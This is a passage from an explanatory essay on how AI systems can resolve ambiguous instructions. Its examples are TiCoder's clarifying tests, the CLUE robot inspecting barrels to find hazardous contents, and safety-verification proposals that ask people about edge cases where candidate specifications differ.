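4. It discards the candidates that conflict with the answer, and keeps the approved test for later use.

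The user never has to read a formula. If each answer rules out half the candidates, four questions are enough to choose among 16. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written programs that they evaluated correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The study was small and used benchmark problems, which are much simpler than most real software. But its participants were far better at judging concrete cases than participants in the capture-the-flag studies were at judging whole specifications.

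A robot can sometimes work out what an order means by looking around instead of asking. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language*, Ravichandran, Diller and colleagues (2026) tell a four-legged robot to "locate the barrel with the hazardous content". The robot has no list of barrels or definition of "hazardous". Their system, CLUE, keeps a written record of what is confirmed, what is suspected and what is still unknown. The robot goes to three possible barrels and finds that one isn't a barrel. It pulls tarpaulins off the other two, reads the signs underneath, and reports the one that contains dangerous chemicals.

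On 15 tasks in three real environments, CLUE's success rate was within seven percentage points of the upper benchmark, an oracle policy. It was more than four times the rate of a language-model planner that got no feedback from its surroundings. Each task accounts for almost seven points, so the comparison with the oracle is rough, but the gap between CLUE and the planner is too large to dismiss.

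The formal problem behind CLUE gives 1 for a correct final answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. A robot that has run out of moves should therefore answer whenever it is more than 50% sure. A designer might want more caution with hazardous barrels, and a penalty of 9 for a wrong answer would raise the threshold to 90%. With either penalty, inspecting a barrel can establish only what is in it. If the sign reads "bleach", the robot still needs to know whether the speaker would call that hazardous.

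Supporters of guaranteed safety allow for this kind of exchange. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate cases where two candidate specifications differ, and Ammann wants tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions. A household robot could turn "keep the blade off when people are around" into several formulas and ask about a case where they differ, such as somebody reaching through the serving hatch. After the person answers, a verifier can work with the formula that remains.

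The questions come only from differences between the candidates, though, so they can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. One remedy is to also show people a few cases on which all the candidates agree, chosen because a mistake there would be serious. This takes more of their time, and somebody has to decide in advance which mistakes would be serious.
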